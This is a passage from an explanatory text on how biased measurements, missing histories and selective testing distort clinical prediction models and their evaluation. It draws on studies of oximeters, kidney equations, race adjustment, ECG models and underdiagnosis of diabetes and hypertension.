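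The bias can also affect scores that depend on changes in oxygen. Sleep clinics judge the severity of sleep apnea by how many times per hour breathing stops or becomes shallow, and they often count an event only if oxygen falls by a set amount. *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026) reports that this method identified roughly 20% fewer of the events visible in airflow in Black participants than in White participants. If a White patient has 18 counted events per hour, a Black patient with the same breathing would have about 14, below the usual threshold of 15 for moderate apnea. Skin pigment would cause such an undercount if it made the oximeter less responsive to changes in oxygen.

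A prediction model that uses oximeter readings learns the average risk at each reading across the patients in its training data. Suppose that among patients with a reading of 94%, 4% of White patients and 12% of Black patients have hidden low oxygen, and that 85% of the training patients are White. A model that cannot infer race will estimate a risk of 5.2% for everyone with that reading, which is slightly too high for White patients and less than half the true risk for Black patients.

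Standard evaluation would reveal some of this error if the label came from arterial samples. If the label is an oximeter reading, such as one below 90% during the next day, the same bias affects both the feature and the label, and the model can appear well calibrated in both groups. Treatment records may not reveal it either, because staff are less likely to give oxygen after a reassuring reading. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* (Kulkarni and Visweswaran, 2026) warns that models may pass on and amplify errors from such devices, especially when the training data includes few patients with darker skin.

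### HbA1c, kidney function and lung function

HbA1c is the share of a person's hemoglobin that has glucose attached to it. Doctors use it to estimate average blood glucose over the previous two to three months, assuming that red blood cells live for about 120 days. In a simple model, glucose attaches at a steady rate, so HbA1c is proportional to the average age of the cells. If a patient's cells live for only 90 days, an HbA1c that would otherwise be 6.8%, which indicates diabetes, is 5.1%, which is normal.

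Sickle cell disease, recent blood loss and some inherited enzyme deficiencies can lower HbA1c by reducing the average age of red blood cells. Iron deficiency can raise it. Some of these conditions are more common in people of African, Mediterranean or Asian ancestry. Doctors can instead measure glucose directly in patients who have these conditions.

HbA1c can also err in the other direction. At the same average glucose, HbA1c tends to be a few tenths of a percentage point higher in Black people than in White people, for reasons researchers still dispute. Some of the 0.6-percentage-point difference between Black and White patients in the study of the cost algorithm could therefore reflect the test rather than worse diabetes. The study's other measures of illness do not depend on HbA1c.

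Laboratories estimate kidney function, the rate at which the kidneys filter blood, from a patient's blood creatinine, age and sex. Because creatinine comes from muscle, the estimate can be too low for a very muscular person and too high for a frail one. Older equations also multiplied the estimate for Black patients, by about 1.16 in one widely used version. *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias* points out that this implied Black people had healthier kidneys than otherwise similar White people. *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* explains that researchers attributed Black Americans' higher average creatinine to greater muscle mass, and that the adjustment delayed diagnosis and eligibility for transplants. A non-Black patient with an estimated rate of 18 would be below the US threshold of 20 for a place on the transplant waiting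 list, but a Black patient with the same creatinine, age and sex would have an estimate of 20.9 and would not yet qualify.

In 2021 a task force of American kidney specialists recommended a new equation for estimating kidney function, fitted without race. On average it slightly underestimates kidney function in Black patients and overestimates it in others. Measuring both creatinine and cystatin C, a protein that depends less on muscle, reduces both errors. Older records still contain estimates from equations that used race, so a developer who removes race from a model but keeps those estimates has not fully removed it.

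Spirometry measures how much air a person can breathe out and how fast. To infer whether the lungs are healthy, doctors compare the result with a reference value for people of the same age, sex and height. For decades, spirometers also lowered the reference value by 10% to 15% for Black people and 4% to 6% for Asian people. Suppose a Black man breathes out 3.0 liters and his unadjusted reference value is 3.9 liters. His result is 77% of the reference value, but 87% if the reference value is lowered by 12%. If a clinic treats anything below 80% as abnormal, the adjustment makes him appear healthy.

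In 2023 the American Thoracic Society and the European Respiratory Society endorsed race-neutral reference values for lung function, which are averaged across groups. An arterial sample can show that an oximeter is wrong, but no comparable test shows what a person's lung volume should be. If smaller average volumes result partly from pollution or poverty, race-specific reference values make that damage look normal. But a single value for everyone may label some healthy people as ill. The choice also affects who qualifies for certain jobs, surgery and disability payments.

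### Histories missing from the record

A model may also use facts that are available only if someone told a clinician or another hospital recorded them. Patients with less access to care have fewer chances to have illnesses diagnosed and documented. Family history depends on what a patient knows about relatives' health and on whether a clinician asks.

Suppose 20% of people in each of two groups have a family history of some cancer. People with a family history have a 10% risk of the cancer, and everyone else has a 2% risk. Doctors record every family history in group A but only half of those in group B. Among people with no recorded history, the true risk is 2.0% in group A and 2.9% in group B, because some people in group B have an unrecorded history. If the groups are equally large, a model that does not use group as an input predicts 2.5% for everyone with no recorded history, which is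 too high for group A and too low for group B.

*The Impact of Differential Feature Under-reporting on Algorithmic Fairness* (Akpinar, Lipton and Chouldechova, 2024) analyzes mathematically what happens when records leave out more information for some groups than for others. This under-reporting is harder to handle than ordinary missing data because nothing marks the gaps. A record of zero hospital stays may mean that a person was never in hospital, or that she was treated somewhere the database does not cover. In the paper's main example, poorer people have more complete records because American public agencies hold medical claims for people on Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes, but usually not for people with private insurance.

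In one model of under-reporting, the outcome is a linear function of the true features, and one feature is randomly recorded as zero, more often in one group than in the other. During training, this under-reporting shrinks the slope of the affected feature and shifts weight to fully recorded features that are correlated with it. The trained model then scores new people with missing histories as if they had no history.

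When a group's records lack an informative feature, its scores usually vary less, so fewer reach a high threshold and the group is selected less often than it should be. The opposite can happen when features tend to offset each other. For example, visits to a pediatrician and visits to an internist may both indicate illness, but children see pediatricians and adults see internists. Akpinar and colleagues found that such cases appear uncommon in practice.

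They also tested the effect on a US county's birth records, using a model that estimates the risk that child protective services will remove a newborn from the family within three years. When they set behavioral health features to zero for mothers who were not on Medicaid, the model selected Medicaid families about 10% more often. The original records were probably already incomplete for privately insured families, so the full effect could be larger. The program they imitated offers selected families voluntary support, but other agencies use similar scores to decide whom to investigate.

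The usual remedies were unreliable. Dropping the behavioral health features reversed the disparity between insurance groups and led the model to select more Black families when it selected fewer than about 7% of all families. In a separate dataset of criminal records, replacing every zero with an estimate overcorrected, because many of the zeros were genuine. Training only on people with nonzero values recovered the true slopes but increased the disparity. The true slope is the wrong one to use if new data will have the same errors, as with noisy blood pressure readings.

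Akpinar and colleagues instead estimate how often each group's histories are recorded, then use these rates to correct the training and to choose a better value to use in place of zero. In the criminal records, this considerably reduced the disparity with no visible loss of accuracy, although the gaps in the records were artificial and the outcomes were partly simulated. Estimating the rates from the data alone requires histories to be missing at random within each group. This is often doubtful in medicine, because people too ill or too poor to see a doctor may be missing more of their history than others in their group.

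### Race as a feature

A simpler remedy is to give the model each patient's group as an input. In the family history example, it could then predict 2.0% for people in group A with no recorded history and 2.9% for those in group B. When the groups are racial, though, this means giving patients different scores because of their race, which many doctors and researchers oppose.

One objection to including race in a prediction model is that it judges individuals by the average of their group. Another is that race is a social category whose relation to health largely reflects racism and inequality, and including it can make those effects look biological. *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence* describes these objections and the opposing concern that leaving race out could make predictions less accurate for everyone, particularly minority groups.

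A race term can also perpetuate the pattern it describes. One calculator for women with a previous cesarean section predicted a lower chance of a successful vaginal birth for Black and Hispanic women. Doctors who saw the lower figure might offer them the option less often, which would keep their rate of vaginal births low.

Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, argue for race adjustment when data quality differs between groups. They studied 77,836 adults aged 40 to 74, about 69% of them Black and the rest White, recruited mainly at community health centers in twelve southeastern US states. Over ten years, 1.5% of the Black participants and 1.3% of the White participants developed colorectal cancer. Yet only 5.9% of Black participants reported a family history of it, compared with 8.4% of White participants,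 and more Black participants said they did not know (7.2% versus 4.4%).

The researchers fitted two models of ten-year cancer risk, using features such as age, smoking and past screening. One left out race, while the other included it and let the effect of family history differ between Black and White participants. The odds ratios below compare the odds of cancer for people with and without a reported family history.

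| Measure | Model without race | Model with race |
|---|---|---|
| Odds ratio for family history, White | 1.26 | 1.80 |
| Odds ratio for family history, Black | 1.26 | 1.02 |
| AUROC, White | 0.612 | 0.613 |
| AUROC, Black | 0.608 | 0.611 |
| Black share of the half with the highest scores | 66.1% | 74.4% |

The model without race underestimated risk for Black participants and overestimated it for White participants. Including race improved calibration in both groups but barely changed how well the model ranked people within each group. A clinic that used the scores to decide whom to screen would invite fewer Black patients if the model left out race.

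Missing family histories alone are unlikely to explain these results. When Zink and colleagues adjusted only for age, the odds ratio for family history was 1.74 in White participants and 0.98 in Black participants. If the true odds ratio were 1.74 in both groups and half of the Black participants with a family history did not report it, about 6% of those with no reported history would have one. This would lower the odds ratio only to about 1.66, well above 1.29, the upper end of the confidence interval for Black participants. False reports of a family history would weaken the association more than missing ones, and differences in screening could also contribute. The results were similar when the researchers coded family history differently or also adjusted for income, education and insurance. The study is therefore good evidence that reported family history is less predictive for Black participants,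 but weaker evidence about why.

Fewer than 7% of participants reported a family history, so most of the rise in the Black share must come from elsewhere. Among participants who reported none, the model with race gave Black participants 1.38 times the odds of cancer. Zink and colleagues attribute this partly to unequal screening, access to care and environmental exposure.

Whether a race term helps depends heavily on the label. Zink and colleagues drew their outcome from cancer registries, death records and participants' own reports, so it did not rely on a single hospital's diagnoses. If the label were doctors' diagnoses, and doctors missed more cancers in Black patients, the same race term would lower Black patients' predicted risk. Zink and colleagues acknowledge that race adjustment may not help when the label is biased, as it was in the cost algorithm.

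Sometimes developers can collect better data instead. For family history, they can record "don't know" separately from "no". For oximeters, *Skin tone corrected pulse oximetry models* explores correcting for skin tone itself, which varies widely within every racial group. Race is also an imperfect feature. Kulkarni and Visweswaran note that health records often omit a patient's race or record it incorrectly.

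## When only some patients are tested

Many diagnoses depend on a test that a doctor must decide to order. The resulting labels are selective, meaning that they are known only for patients whom someone decided to test, and the record cannot show what the test would have found in everyone else. A pulse oximeter, by contrast, gives a reading for every patient who wears one, though the reading may be wrong.

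### Verification bias

Verification bias arises when an earlier test result influences which patients receive the reference standard. Begg and Greenes analyzed this version of the problem in 1983, decades before machine learning reached hospitals.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease. A new blood test is positive in 70 of them and in 90 of the 900 healthy patients, so it detects 70% of cases and has a specificity of 90%. Doctors send every patient with a positive result for a biopsy, but only one in ten of those with a negative result. The biopsies find the disease in 70 patients with positive results and 3 with negative results, so the blood test appears to detect 70 of 73 cases, or 96%. Its specificity appears to be 47%, because the biopsies reveal 90 false positives but confirm only 81 true negatives.

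This error is easy to correct by counting each biopsied patient with a negative blood test ten times, because the blood test alone determined who was likely to have a biopsy. The correction is harder in practice because doctors usually have other reasons for ordering a test and do not record all of them.

Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues gave the general problem its current name in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). In their bail example, a court learns whether a defendant would fail to return for trial only if the judge releases the defendant. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024), which proposes a way to infer the missing labels, lists similar cases in lending, hiring, child welfare and wildlife conservation. D'Amour points out in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (2025) that in all of these cases, the data for evaluating a new system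 come from the decisions it is supposed to improve.

The problem is worse when the decision-maker has information that the model lacks. Two patients can have identical records even though one is gray and sweating. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that the data then determine only a range of possible values for some measures of performance. To get a single figure, researchers must assume that the recorded information explains who was tested and that every kind of patient had some chance of being tested.

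### Counting untested patients as healthy, or leaving them out

Developers usually either label untested patients as healthy or remove them from the data. These two choices can produce opposite errors.

Suppose two groups each contain 10,000 people, and 1,000 people in each group have kidney disease. In group A, doctors test 4,000 people and find 800 cases. In group B, they test only the 1,000 who seem sickest and find 500.

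| Group | True rate | Rate if the untested count as healthy | Rate if the untested are left out | True rate among the untested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 8% | 20% | 3.3% |
| B | 10% | 5% | 50% | 5.6% |

Groups A and B are equally ill, but counting untested patients as healthy makes group B appear healthier than group A, while excluding them makes group B appear far sicker.

If untested patients are counted as healthy and the test is accurate, the detection rate equals the share of ill people who were tested, which is 80% in group A and 50% in group B. Many developers accept this error because the alternative limits what they can build. With some definitions, the error is unavoidable. Many sepsis models, for example, use definitions based on laboratory tests, so patients without those tests automatically count as negative.

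Leaving out untested patients can discard most of the data, and the resulting model describes only the people doctors already suspected of having the condition. The 50% rate in group B is not a useful estimate for the 9,000 people nobody tested, who are the ones for whom a prediction could change a decision.

Even so, leaving them out can give correct predictions if doctors chose whom to test using only information that the model also receives. Tested and untested patients with the same features x would then have the same risk:

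P(disease | x, tested) = P(disease | x)

But the model also needs to learn from tested patients of every kind. If doctors never test people under 40 without symptoms, reweighting the tested patients cannot reveal the risk in that group. In *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) warn that standard adjustments for selection often fail for selective labels, even when the model has all the relevant information.

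### Disparate censorship

Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022), in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, studied what happens when developers count untested patients as healthy and doctors test some groups more than others. They call a difference in overall testing rates "disparate censorship". They use "undertesting" more narrowly, to mean that doctors test one group less than another at the same level of risk. Different overall rates may be justified if one group is at higher risk, and equal overall rates can conceal undertesting if the higher-risk group should have had more tests.

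Undertesting does not always make a model perform worse for one group than for another. If two groups have the same mix of features, and the same features carry the same risk in both, a model cannot distinguish the groups. The missing diagnoses then make its predictions too low for both groups, to the same degree.

When the groups have different features, the effect of undertesting depends on which group doctors undertest. In simulations by Chang and colleagues, the gap in performance grew as they raised the risk threshold for testing the higher-risk group. Undertesting the lower-risk group instead produced a gap in AUROC of at most 0.01. The higher-risk group contains most of the ill patients, so undertesting it removes many more positive labels.

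The same symptoms can also imply different risks in different groups, as they may for heart attacks in women and men. When they do, undertesting a group leaves the model's ranking of patients within that group intact only if the cases doctors miss are those whose symptoms imply the least risk in that group. If doctors look for symptoms typical of men, they will miss women at every level of risk, and the model will learn to rank women in the wrong order.

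Comparing each group's AUROC can hide much of the damage. The researchers also measured how often a model ranks an ill patient from one group above a healthy patient from the other, in each direction. In one series of simulations, they kept the testing thresholds fixed and moved the two groups' features further apart. The gap between the groups' own AUROCs never exceeded 0.02, while the gap between the two cross-group rates rose from almost nothing to 0.11. The larger gap would affect a hospital that ranks all its patients on one list.

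These simulations assume perfectly accurate tests and features that completely determine who is ill. They show when gaps can arise, but not how large the gaps are in real hospitals.

### How much testing differs by race

The same researchers looked for disparate censorship in MIMIC-IV, a collection of records from a Boston hospital that is widely used to train clinical models. Black patients were less likely than White patients to receive most of the common tests they examined. But White patients at the hospital were older, so the comparison could not show whether doctors treated similar patients differently.

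Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues (2024), in *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias*, made a closer comparison using 336,824 emergency visits at the Boston hospital and 541,310 at the University of Michigan. Where possible, they paired each Black patient's visit with a White patient's visit that matched it exactly on age, sex, main complaint and triage score (a nurse's rating of urgency).

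Matching removed most of the difference. Before matching, 69.6% of White patients and 60.5% of Black patients in Boston had a complete blood count. Afterward, the figures were 63.0% and 61.3%. The table shows the matched results. Differences are in percentage points and were calculated before rounding.

| Test | White patients, Boston | Black patients, Boston | Difference, Boston | Difference, Michigan |
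|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete blood count | 63.0% | 61.3% | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| Metabolic panel | 63.2% | 61.7% | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Blood culture | 10.3% | 9.5% | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Troponin | 17.2% | 19.3% | −2.1 | −2.2 |

Black patients were more likely to have a troponin test, which detects damage to the heart muscle. A model trained on these records could therefore understate Black patients' risk for one disease but not another.

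The remaining differences are small but could matter for rarer tests. Black patients in Boston had about 8% fewer blood cultures than matched White patients. If the missing cultures would have been positive as often as those taken, a label based on cultures would miss 8% more infections in Black patients. The true effect is probably smaller, because doctors are most likely to skip a culture when they think infection is unlikely.

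The study can't show which group received the right amount of testing. White patients may have had unnecessary blood counts. Matching patients on four characteristics also leaves out other illnesses and much of their history. Triage scores can be biased too, although the results were similar without them. Abu Hussein, Pradhan and colleagues (2025), in *Potential source of bias in AI models*, suggest that sex and language proficiency, as well as race, may affect who is tested.

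### Performance among patients with labels

Selective labels affect evaluation as well as training. In *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates*, Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen (2022) simulated 10,000 patients and a perfectly calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.84. They then hid some labels in five ways and measured the model's performance among the patients whose labels remained.

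| Patients most likely to have a label | AUROC among labeled patients | Apparent calibration |
|---|---|---|
| No pattern | 0.84 | Correct |
| Those whose outcome is hard to predict | 0.68 | Correct |
| Those whose outcome is easy to predict | 0.91 | Correct |
| Those without the condition | 0.84 | Risk seems overestimated |
| Those with the condition | 0.84 | Risk seems underestimated |

Selection by features changes the AUROC because it changes how difficult the remaining patients are to rank. It does not change calibration, since patients with the same features still have the same risk. Selection by the outcome changes calibration but not the AUROC. For example, removing half of the healthy patients at random makes the disease more common at every predicted risk, but the AUROC stays the same because it compares ill patients with healthy ones. Doctors select patients in both ways at once,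 so neither measure is reliable when calculated only on tested patients.

A model that works well can appear to fail because doctors act on its predictions. Corbin and colleagues trained models on Stanford records to predict whether three common blood tests would give abnormal results. They imagined an alert that advises doctors to cancel a test when the model is confident of the result. If doctors follow the advice, only the uncertain cases remain in the data. The AUROC among tests that doctors still ordered was up to 20% below the true figure, so a hospital might switch off a model that was working as intended.

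One solution is to withhold a small share of the alerts at random. If the system withholds 5%, each test done after a withheld alert counts 20 times in the evaluation. This works like the correction for biopsies, and in simulations it recovered the true AUROC. Because the alerts are withheld at random, nobody has to know why doctors follow or ignore alerts. The estimate becomes noisy if the system withholds very few alerts.

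Withholding an alert means that the patient has one blood test, which the doctor wanted to order anyway. Giving an invasive test to randomly chosen patients whom doctors would have sent home would be much harder to justify.

### Later outcomes in place of missing labels

Doctors can confirm a blocked heart artery with cardiac catheterization, threading a thin tube into the heart's arteries and injecting dye. The procedure carries risks, so most people who come to an emergency department with possible heart trouble never have it. In *Diagnosing Physician Error* (2022), Mullainathan and Obermeyer asked whether doctors test the right patients.

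They trained a model on tested patients to predict which of them would then receive a stent or bypass surgery. Over-testing was fairly easy to check because the test results were available. Doctors had tested many patients whose predicted risk was low, and those tests seldom led to treatment.

Under-testing was harder to show. The model also assigned high risks to many patients whom doctors had not tested, but the doctors might have had good reasons not to test that were missing from the record. The researchers therefore looked at what later happened to these patients. An untreated blocked artery makes a heart attack or death more likely in the following weeks, and hospitals record these events whether or not anyone ordered a test. Untested patients with high predicted risks did have these events at high rates.

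A later event is only a proxy, because some blocked arteries cause no trouble within a month and some people die of other causes. Doctors may also have avoided testing frail patients who could not have tolerated treatment. Mullainathan and Obermeyer therefore added a natural experiment based on differences in testing rates between emergency shifts. High-risk patients who happened to arrive during shifts with more testing fared better, whereas low-risk patients gained little. Doctors were testing too many low-risk patients and too few high-risk ones, which a general instruction to test more or less would not fix.

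### When testing makes normal tracings look dangerous

A similar check gave a very different result for models that read only an electrocardiogram (ECG), a tracing of the heart's electrical activity. In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer, 2026), models that performed well among tested patients ranked untested patients roughly backwards.

The target was acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart muscle. Some forms change the ECG in characteristic ways. Others, such as unstable angina, can occur with a normal ECG, and doctors recognize them from symptoms and further tests. These forms would be hard to predict from an ECG if every patient had a definitive test, but selective testing can make them seem predictable.

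Suppose that 5% of patients have a hidden form of the disease, whatever their ECG looks like. Among 1,000 patients with a normal ECG, 50 have it. Doctors catheterize 20 of those 50 because their symptoms are worrying, and only 19 of the other 950. The hidden disease is then present in 51% of the 39 tested patients but only 3% of the 961 untested patients.

Doctors are likely to catheterize people with abnormal ECGs whatever their symptoms. Of another 1,000 people, all with abnormal ECGs, doctors catheterize 45 of the 50 with hidden disease and 760 of the other 950. Only about 6% of those tested have hidden disease. A model trained on tested patients would learn that a normal ECG is a strong sign of hidden disease, although the two are unrelated in the population.

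Bayes' rule gives the general result. Let π be the share of patients with the hidden disease. For patients with tracing x, let a(x) be the probability of a test if they have the hidden disease, and b(x) the probability if they do not. Then:

odds of hidden disease among the tested = π / (1 − π) × a(x) / b(x)

odds of hidden disease among the untested = π / (1 − π) × (1 − a(x)) / (1 − b(x))

For the normal tracings in the example, a is 40% and b is 2%, so being tested multiplies the odds by 20. For the abnormal tracings, a is 90% and b is 80%, so being tested barely changes the odds.

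Whether this reverses the model's ranking depends on how much visible disease there is. Suppose that 1% of patients with normal tracings and 30% of those with abnormal ones have a form that the ECG can detect, and that these shares are the same in tested and untested patients. Adding the two kinds of disease gives approximate total risks:

| Tracing | Tested patients | Untested patients |
|---|---|---|
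| Normal | 52% | 4% |
| Abnormal | 36% | 33% |

A model that learned the tested patients' risks perfectly would put the untested patients in the wrong order.

In a simulation, Schubert and colleagues confirmed that the reversal requires both a large share of hidden cases and testing targeted at people with suspicious symptoms. When hidden cases made up 70% of all cases, the AUROC among untested patients fell to 0.38 as testing became fully targeted. With fully targeted testing, the AUROC fell below chance once hidden cases made up about 35% to 40% of the total.

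### The evidence from heart patients

The researchers then studied emergency patients at an American hospital. They adapted three neural networks, already trained on large collections of ECGs, to predict which catheterized patients would receive a stent or bypass surgery within ten days. The models had AUROCs of 0.740 to 0.770 among catheterized patients. The untested group covered 65,854 visits in which the patient had neither catheterization nor a stress test. These visits had no label for stents or bypass surgery, so the researchers tested the models against major cardiovascular events within 30 days instead. For these events, the AUROCs were 0.381 to 0.478.

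The two sets of figures differ in outcome as well as patients, so the drop does not measure the effect of selective testing alone. Doctors also choose who gets a stent, and they may decide against one for a very frail patient. That patient would count as a negative case in training but be more likely to die within a month. A model that learned this pattern correctly could therefore rank patients who die as lower risk than those who survive.

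In a second experiment, Schubert and colleagues changed only the training target. They used ECGs from 18,909 patients in Chongqing, China, all of whom had undergone angiography, which images the heart's arteries. They trained a separate model for each form of the disease and tested every model on the American patients. This time they reported the same outcome, 30-day events, for catheterized and untested patients.

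| Form of disease the model was trained to predict | AUROC for that form, Chongqing | AUROC for 30-day events, catheterized | AUROC for 30-day events, untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack with a characteristic ECG change (STEMI) | 0.908 | 0.633 | 0.693 |
| Heart attack from a fully or nearly blocked artery | 0.866 | 0.633 | 0.709 |
| Heart attack without that ECG change (NSTEMI) | 0.737 | 0.613 | 0.680 |
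| Any acute coronary syndrome | 0.648 | 0.573 | 0.517 |
| Unstable angina | 0.618 | 0.402 | 0.310 |

The models trained on heart attacks remained useful among untested patients, with AUROCs of 0.680 to 0.709. The unstable angina model tended to give lower scores to untested patients at higher risk. Among the tenth with the lowest scores, 34.3% had a major event within 30 days, compared with 5.7% of the tenth with the highest scores. The model for any acute coronary syndrome mixed the two patterns, so events were most common among patients with the lowest and highest scores, and its AUROC was close to chance.

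These results fit the theory, but the unstable angina model's AUROC was already below chance among catheterized patients, at 0.402, so moving from tested to untested patients cannot explain the whole reversal. The label may be part of the cause. In Chongqing, most patients with heart attacks counted as negative cases for unstable angina, so the model could have learned to give low scores to tracings that show a heart attack. It would then rank later events backwards even if doctors tested everyone. Consistent with this, its AUROC in Chongqing for any acute coronary syndrome was only 0.462, although most patients with the syndrome had unstable angina.

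The practical advice still holds despite this objection, because an ECG model trained on heart attacks did better in both groups. Following it also requires less knowledge than correcting for selection. In the simulation, reweighting the tested patients by how likely they were to be tested, given their ECG, left the AUROC at 0.378. Weights that also accounted for the symptoms doctors had seen raised it to 0.638. Training only on the visible disease also gave 0.638, without any information about why doctors ordered tests, but the predicted percentages were too low because they left out the hidden cases.

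Training only on visible disease does require labels that distinguish one form from another, and the model won't learn to detect the forms that aren't visible. A developer who wants to detect unstable angina would have to add symptoms and blood tests to the model's inputs. Schubert and colleagues expect a similar problem with mammograms. Some early breast cancers appear as specks of calcium, while invasive lobular cancer can be invisible on the image and be found because a woman or her doctor feels a lump. A model trained on all biopsy-confirmed cancers would learn from both kinds and might learn to classify some normal-looking mammograms as suspicious.

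## How underdiagnosis and misdiagnosis differ between groups

Selective testing is one reason doctors detect a disease more often in some groups than in others. People may also never see a doctor about their symptoms, or see one who mistakes the illness for something else. Underdiagnosis means a person has a condition that clinicians have not recorded. Misdiagnosis means a person has received the wrong diagnosis, which can put two errors in the data. If a woman with severe depression has a chart that says schizophrenia, the training data will be missing a case of depression and include a false case of schizophrenia.

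Researchers cannot tell from the recorded rate alone how many cases doctors missed. If there are no false positives, the recorded rate equals the true prevalence times the detection rate. A recorded rate of 6% could mean that 10% of a group are ill and doctors find 60% of them, or that 6.7% are ill and doctors find 90%. To tell these apart, researchers need another way to find people who are ill.

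### How researchers find missed cases

The most direct way to measure underdiagnosis is to test a random sample of the population. In NHANES, interviewers ask participants whether a doctor or other health professional has ever told them they have diabetes, and staff take blood samples. Participants who answer no are counted as undiagnosed if their fasting glucose is at least 126 mg/dL or their HbA1c is at least 6.5%. *Prevalence of Total, Diagnosed, and Undiagnosed Diabetes in Adults* (Gwira, Fryar and Gu, 2024) reports that 15.8% of American adults had diabetes in 2021–2023, including 4.5% who had no diagnosis. Doctors had therefore detected about 72% of cases.

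These surveys rely on what people remember and are willing to say. *The Undoing of a Diagnosis* (Qian and Chen, 2025) compared survey answers with insurance claims for 6,134 older Americans who probably had dementia. Of those with a dementia diagnosis in their claims, 41% had not reported it. Many had also failed to report diabetes or high blood pressure. Forgetting is presumably rarer among younger people, but any forgotten diagnosis makes underdiagnosis look more common than it is.

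A survey visit can also mismeasure the condition itself. Blood pressure, for example, often rises when a nurse measures it. *Measurement error adjusted prevalence of undiagnosed hypertension in England* therefore uses estimates of each participant's blood pressure outside the clinic, and puts the number of people aged 40 or over with undiagnosed hypertension at 4.2 million.

Expert review takes less effort because the patients' records already exist. Physicians read the charts and apply the clinical criteria, as in the German sepsis study. But they can find only what someone wrote down, and only in people who had a chart. Reviewers who know how a case ended may also think the early signs were more obvious than they were.

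Psychiatrists have no blood test to serve as a reference standard, so researchers use structured interviews, in which a trained interviewer asks fixed questions about each diagnostic criterion. *Misdiagnosis, detection rate, and associated factors of severe psychiatric disorders* compared such interviews with the chart diagnoses of 309 patients in Ethiopia. Of the 92 patients who met the interview criteria for major depression, only 39 had that diagnosis in their charts, and 29 were recorded as having schizophrenia. The interviews still depend on what patients disclose and how the interviewer interprets it, and the study included only people who had reached a psychiatric center.

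To find missed emergencies such as heart attacks, researchers can search insurance claims for patients a hospital sent home who soon returned with the condition. *How to Approach Patients with Acute Chest Pain* cites an analysis of Medicare claims by Waxman and colleagues, who found that emergency departments missed more than 2% of heart attacks throughout 2006–2014. Counting return visits overlooks patients who die at home or whose heart attack nobody recognizes, and wrongly includes some whose heart attack began after they left. If people in one group are less likely to come back, their doctors will appear to miss fewer cases.

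### Diabetes and high blood pressure

A group can have more undiagnosed disease than another even if doctors detect it equally well in both. *Risk factors for pre-diabetes and undiagnosed type 2 diabetes in England* (Office for National Statistics, 2024) used survey data and blood samples from 26,751 adults. About 5% of Black and Asian adults had undiagnosed type 2 diabetes, compared with 2% of White, Mixed and Other adults. But among people who had the disease, the share without a diagnosis was similar in both categories, so the gap arose because diabetes was more common among Black and Asian adults.

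The second comparison is the relevant one for a label because it gives the detection rate. It suggests that English records understate diabetes by about the same proportion in both categories. However, the analysis combined Black and Asian people, which could hide a difference between them, and it identified undiagnosed cases by HbA1c alone, which may overstate diabetes in Black people.

American data are less clear. The next table comes from CDC's *National Diabetes Statistics Report*, which uses NHANES results from January 2017 to March 2020. The last column is the diagnosed share divided by the total.

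| Group | Diagnosed | Undiagnosed | Total | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 11.0% | 2.7% | 13.6% | 81% |
| Black | 12.7% | 4.7% | 17.4% | 73% |
| Hispanic | 11.1% | 4.4% | 15.5% | 72% |
| Asian | 11.3% | 5.4% | 16.7% | 68% |

Diagnosed diabetes is almost equally common in White and Asian adults, but blood tests show a rate 3 percentage points higher in Asian adults. If that difference is real, a model trained on diagnoses would miss it. The estimates are imprecise because the survey found few undiagnosed people in each group. The 95% confidence interval for undiagnosed diabetes is 1.7% to 4.2% in White adults and 3.5% to 8.3% in Asian adults.

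*Diabetes prevalence and management patterns in US adults, 2001–2023* (Hu, Le and colleagues, 2025) gives further reason for doubt. It used the same survey but included data up to 2023, with 1,104 diagnosed and 429 undiagnosed participants in the most recent years. Black people made up 14% of the diagnosed and 16% of the undiagnosed, which implies only a small gap. Asian people made up 6% of the diagnosed and 4% of the undiagnosed, which would mean that doctors detected a larger share of diabetes cases in Asian adults than in others, though the 4% figure is based on only 17 people.

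The gap by insurance status is much larger. Uninsured people made up 5.5% of people with diagnosed diabetes and 15% of those with undiagnosed diabetes. In the raw counts, 53 of 133 uninsured participants with diabetes were undiagnosed (40%), compared with 374 of 1,397 insured participants (27%).

Other groups differ little, or in the opposite direction from what might be expected. The figures from Gwira and colleagues imply detection rates of 72% in men and 71% in women. The rates were 74% among people with a high school education or less and 68% among those with a bachelor's degree, although the two education groups did not differ significantly in undiagnosed diabetes. In England, half of the people aged 16 to 44 who had type 2 diabetes were undiagnosed, compared with 27% of those aged 75 or over. People in better general health were also more likely to be undiagnosed. Doctors probably look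 for diabetes less often in patients who seem unlikely to have it.

*Risk factors of undiagnosed and uncontrolled hypertension in primary care patients*, an American study of 668 Black and 19,671 White patients with hypertension, found better detection in Black patients once age was taken into account. Before accounting for age, 28% of each group had no diagnosis.

| Age | Undiagnosed, Black patients | Undiagnosed, White patients |
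|---|---|---|
| 18–44 | 48.2% | 51.8% |
| 45–64 | 21.9% | 27.8% |
| 65 and over | 7.2% | 14.9% |

At every age, Black patients were less likely to have undiagnosed hypertension. The overall figures matched only because the Black patients were younger on average, and doctors miss hypertension more often in younger patients. Doctors may check Black patients more carefully because they know hypertension is common in this group. The study could not count people who never visit a clinic, so it does not show that detection is better in the Black population as a whole.

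Estimates for whole countries also vary widely. *Hypertension prevalence, detection, treatment and control among 1.4 million adults in England* found that about half of hypertension was undetected, while earlier household surveys put the figure at 29%. Among participants who reported no diagnosis, 33.2% of men and 21.2% of women had high blood pressure readings. Men also have hypertension more often, so this difference does not show that doctors miss a larger share of cases in men.

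### Dementia in Black and Hispanic older adults

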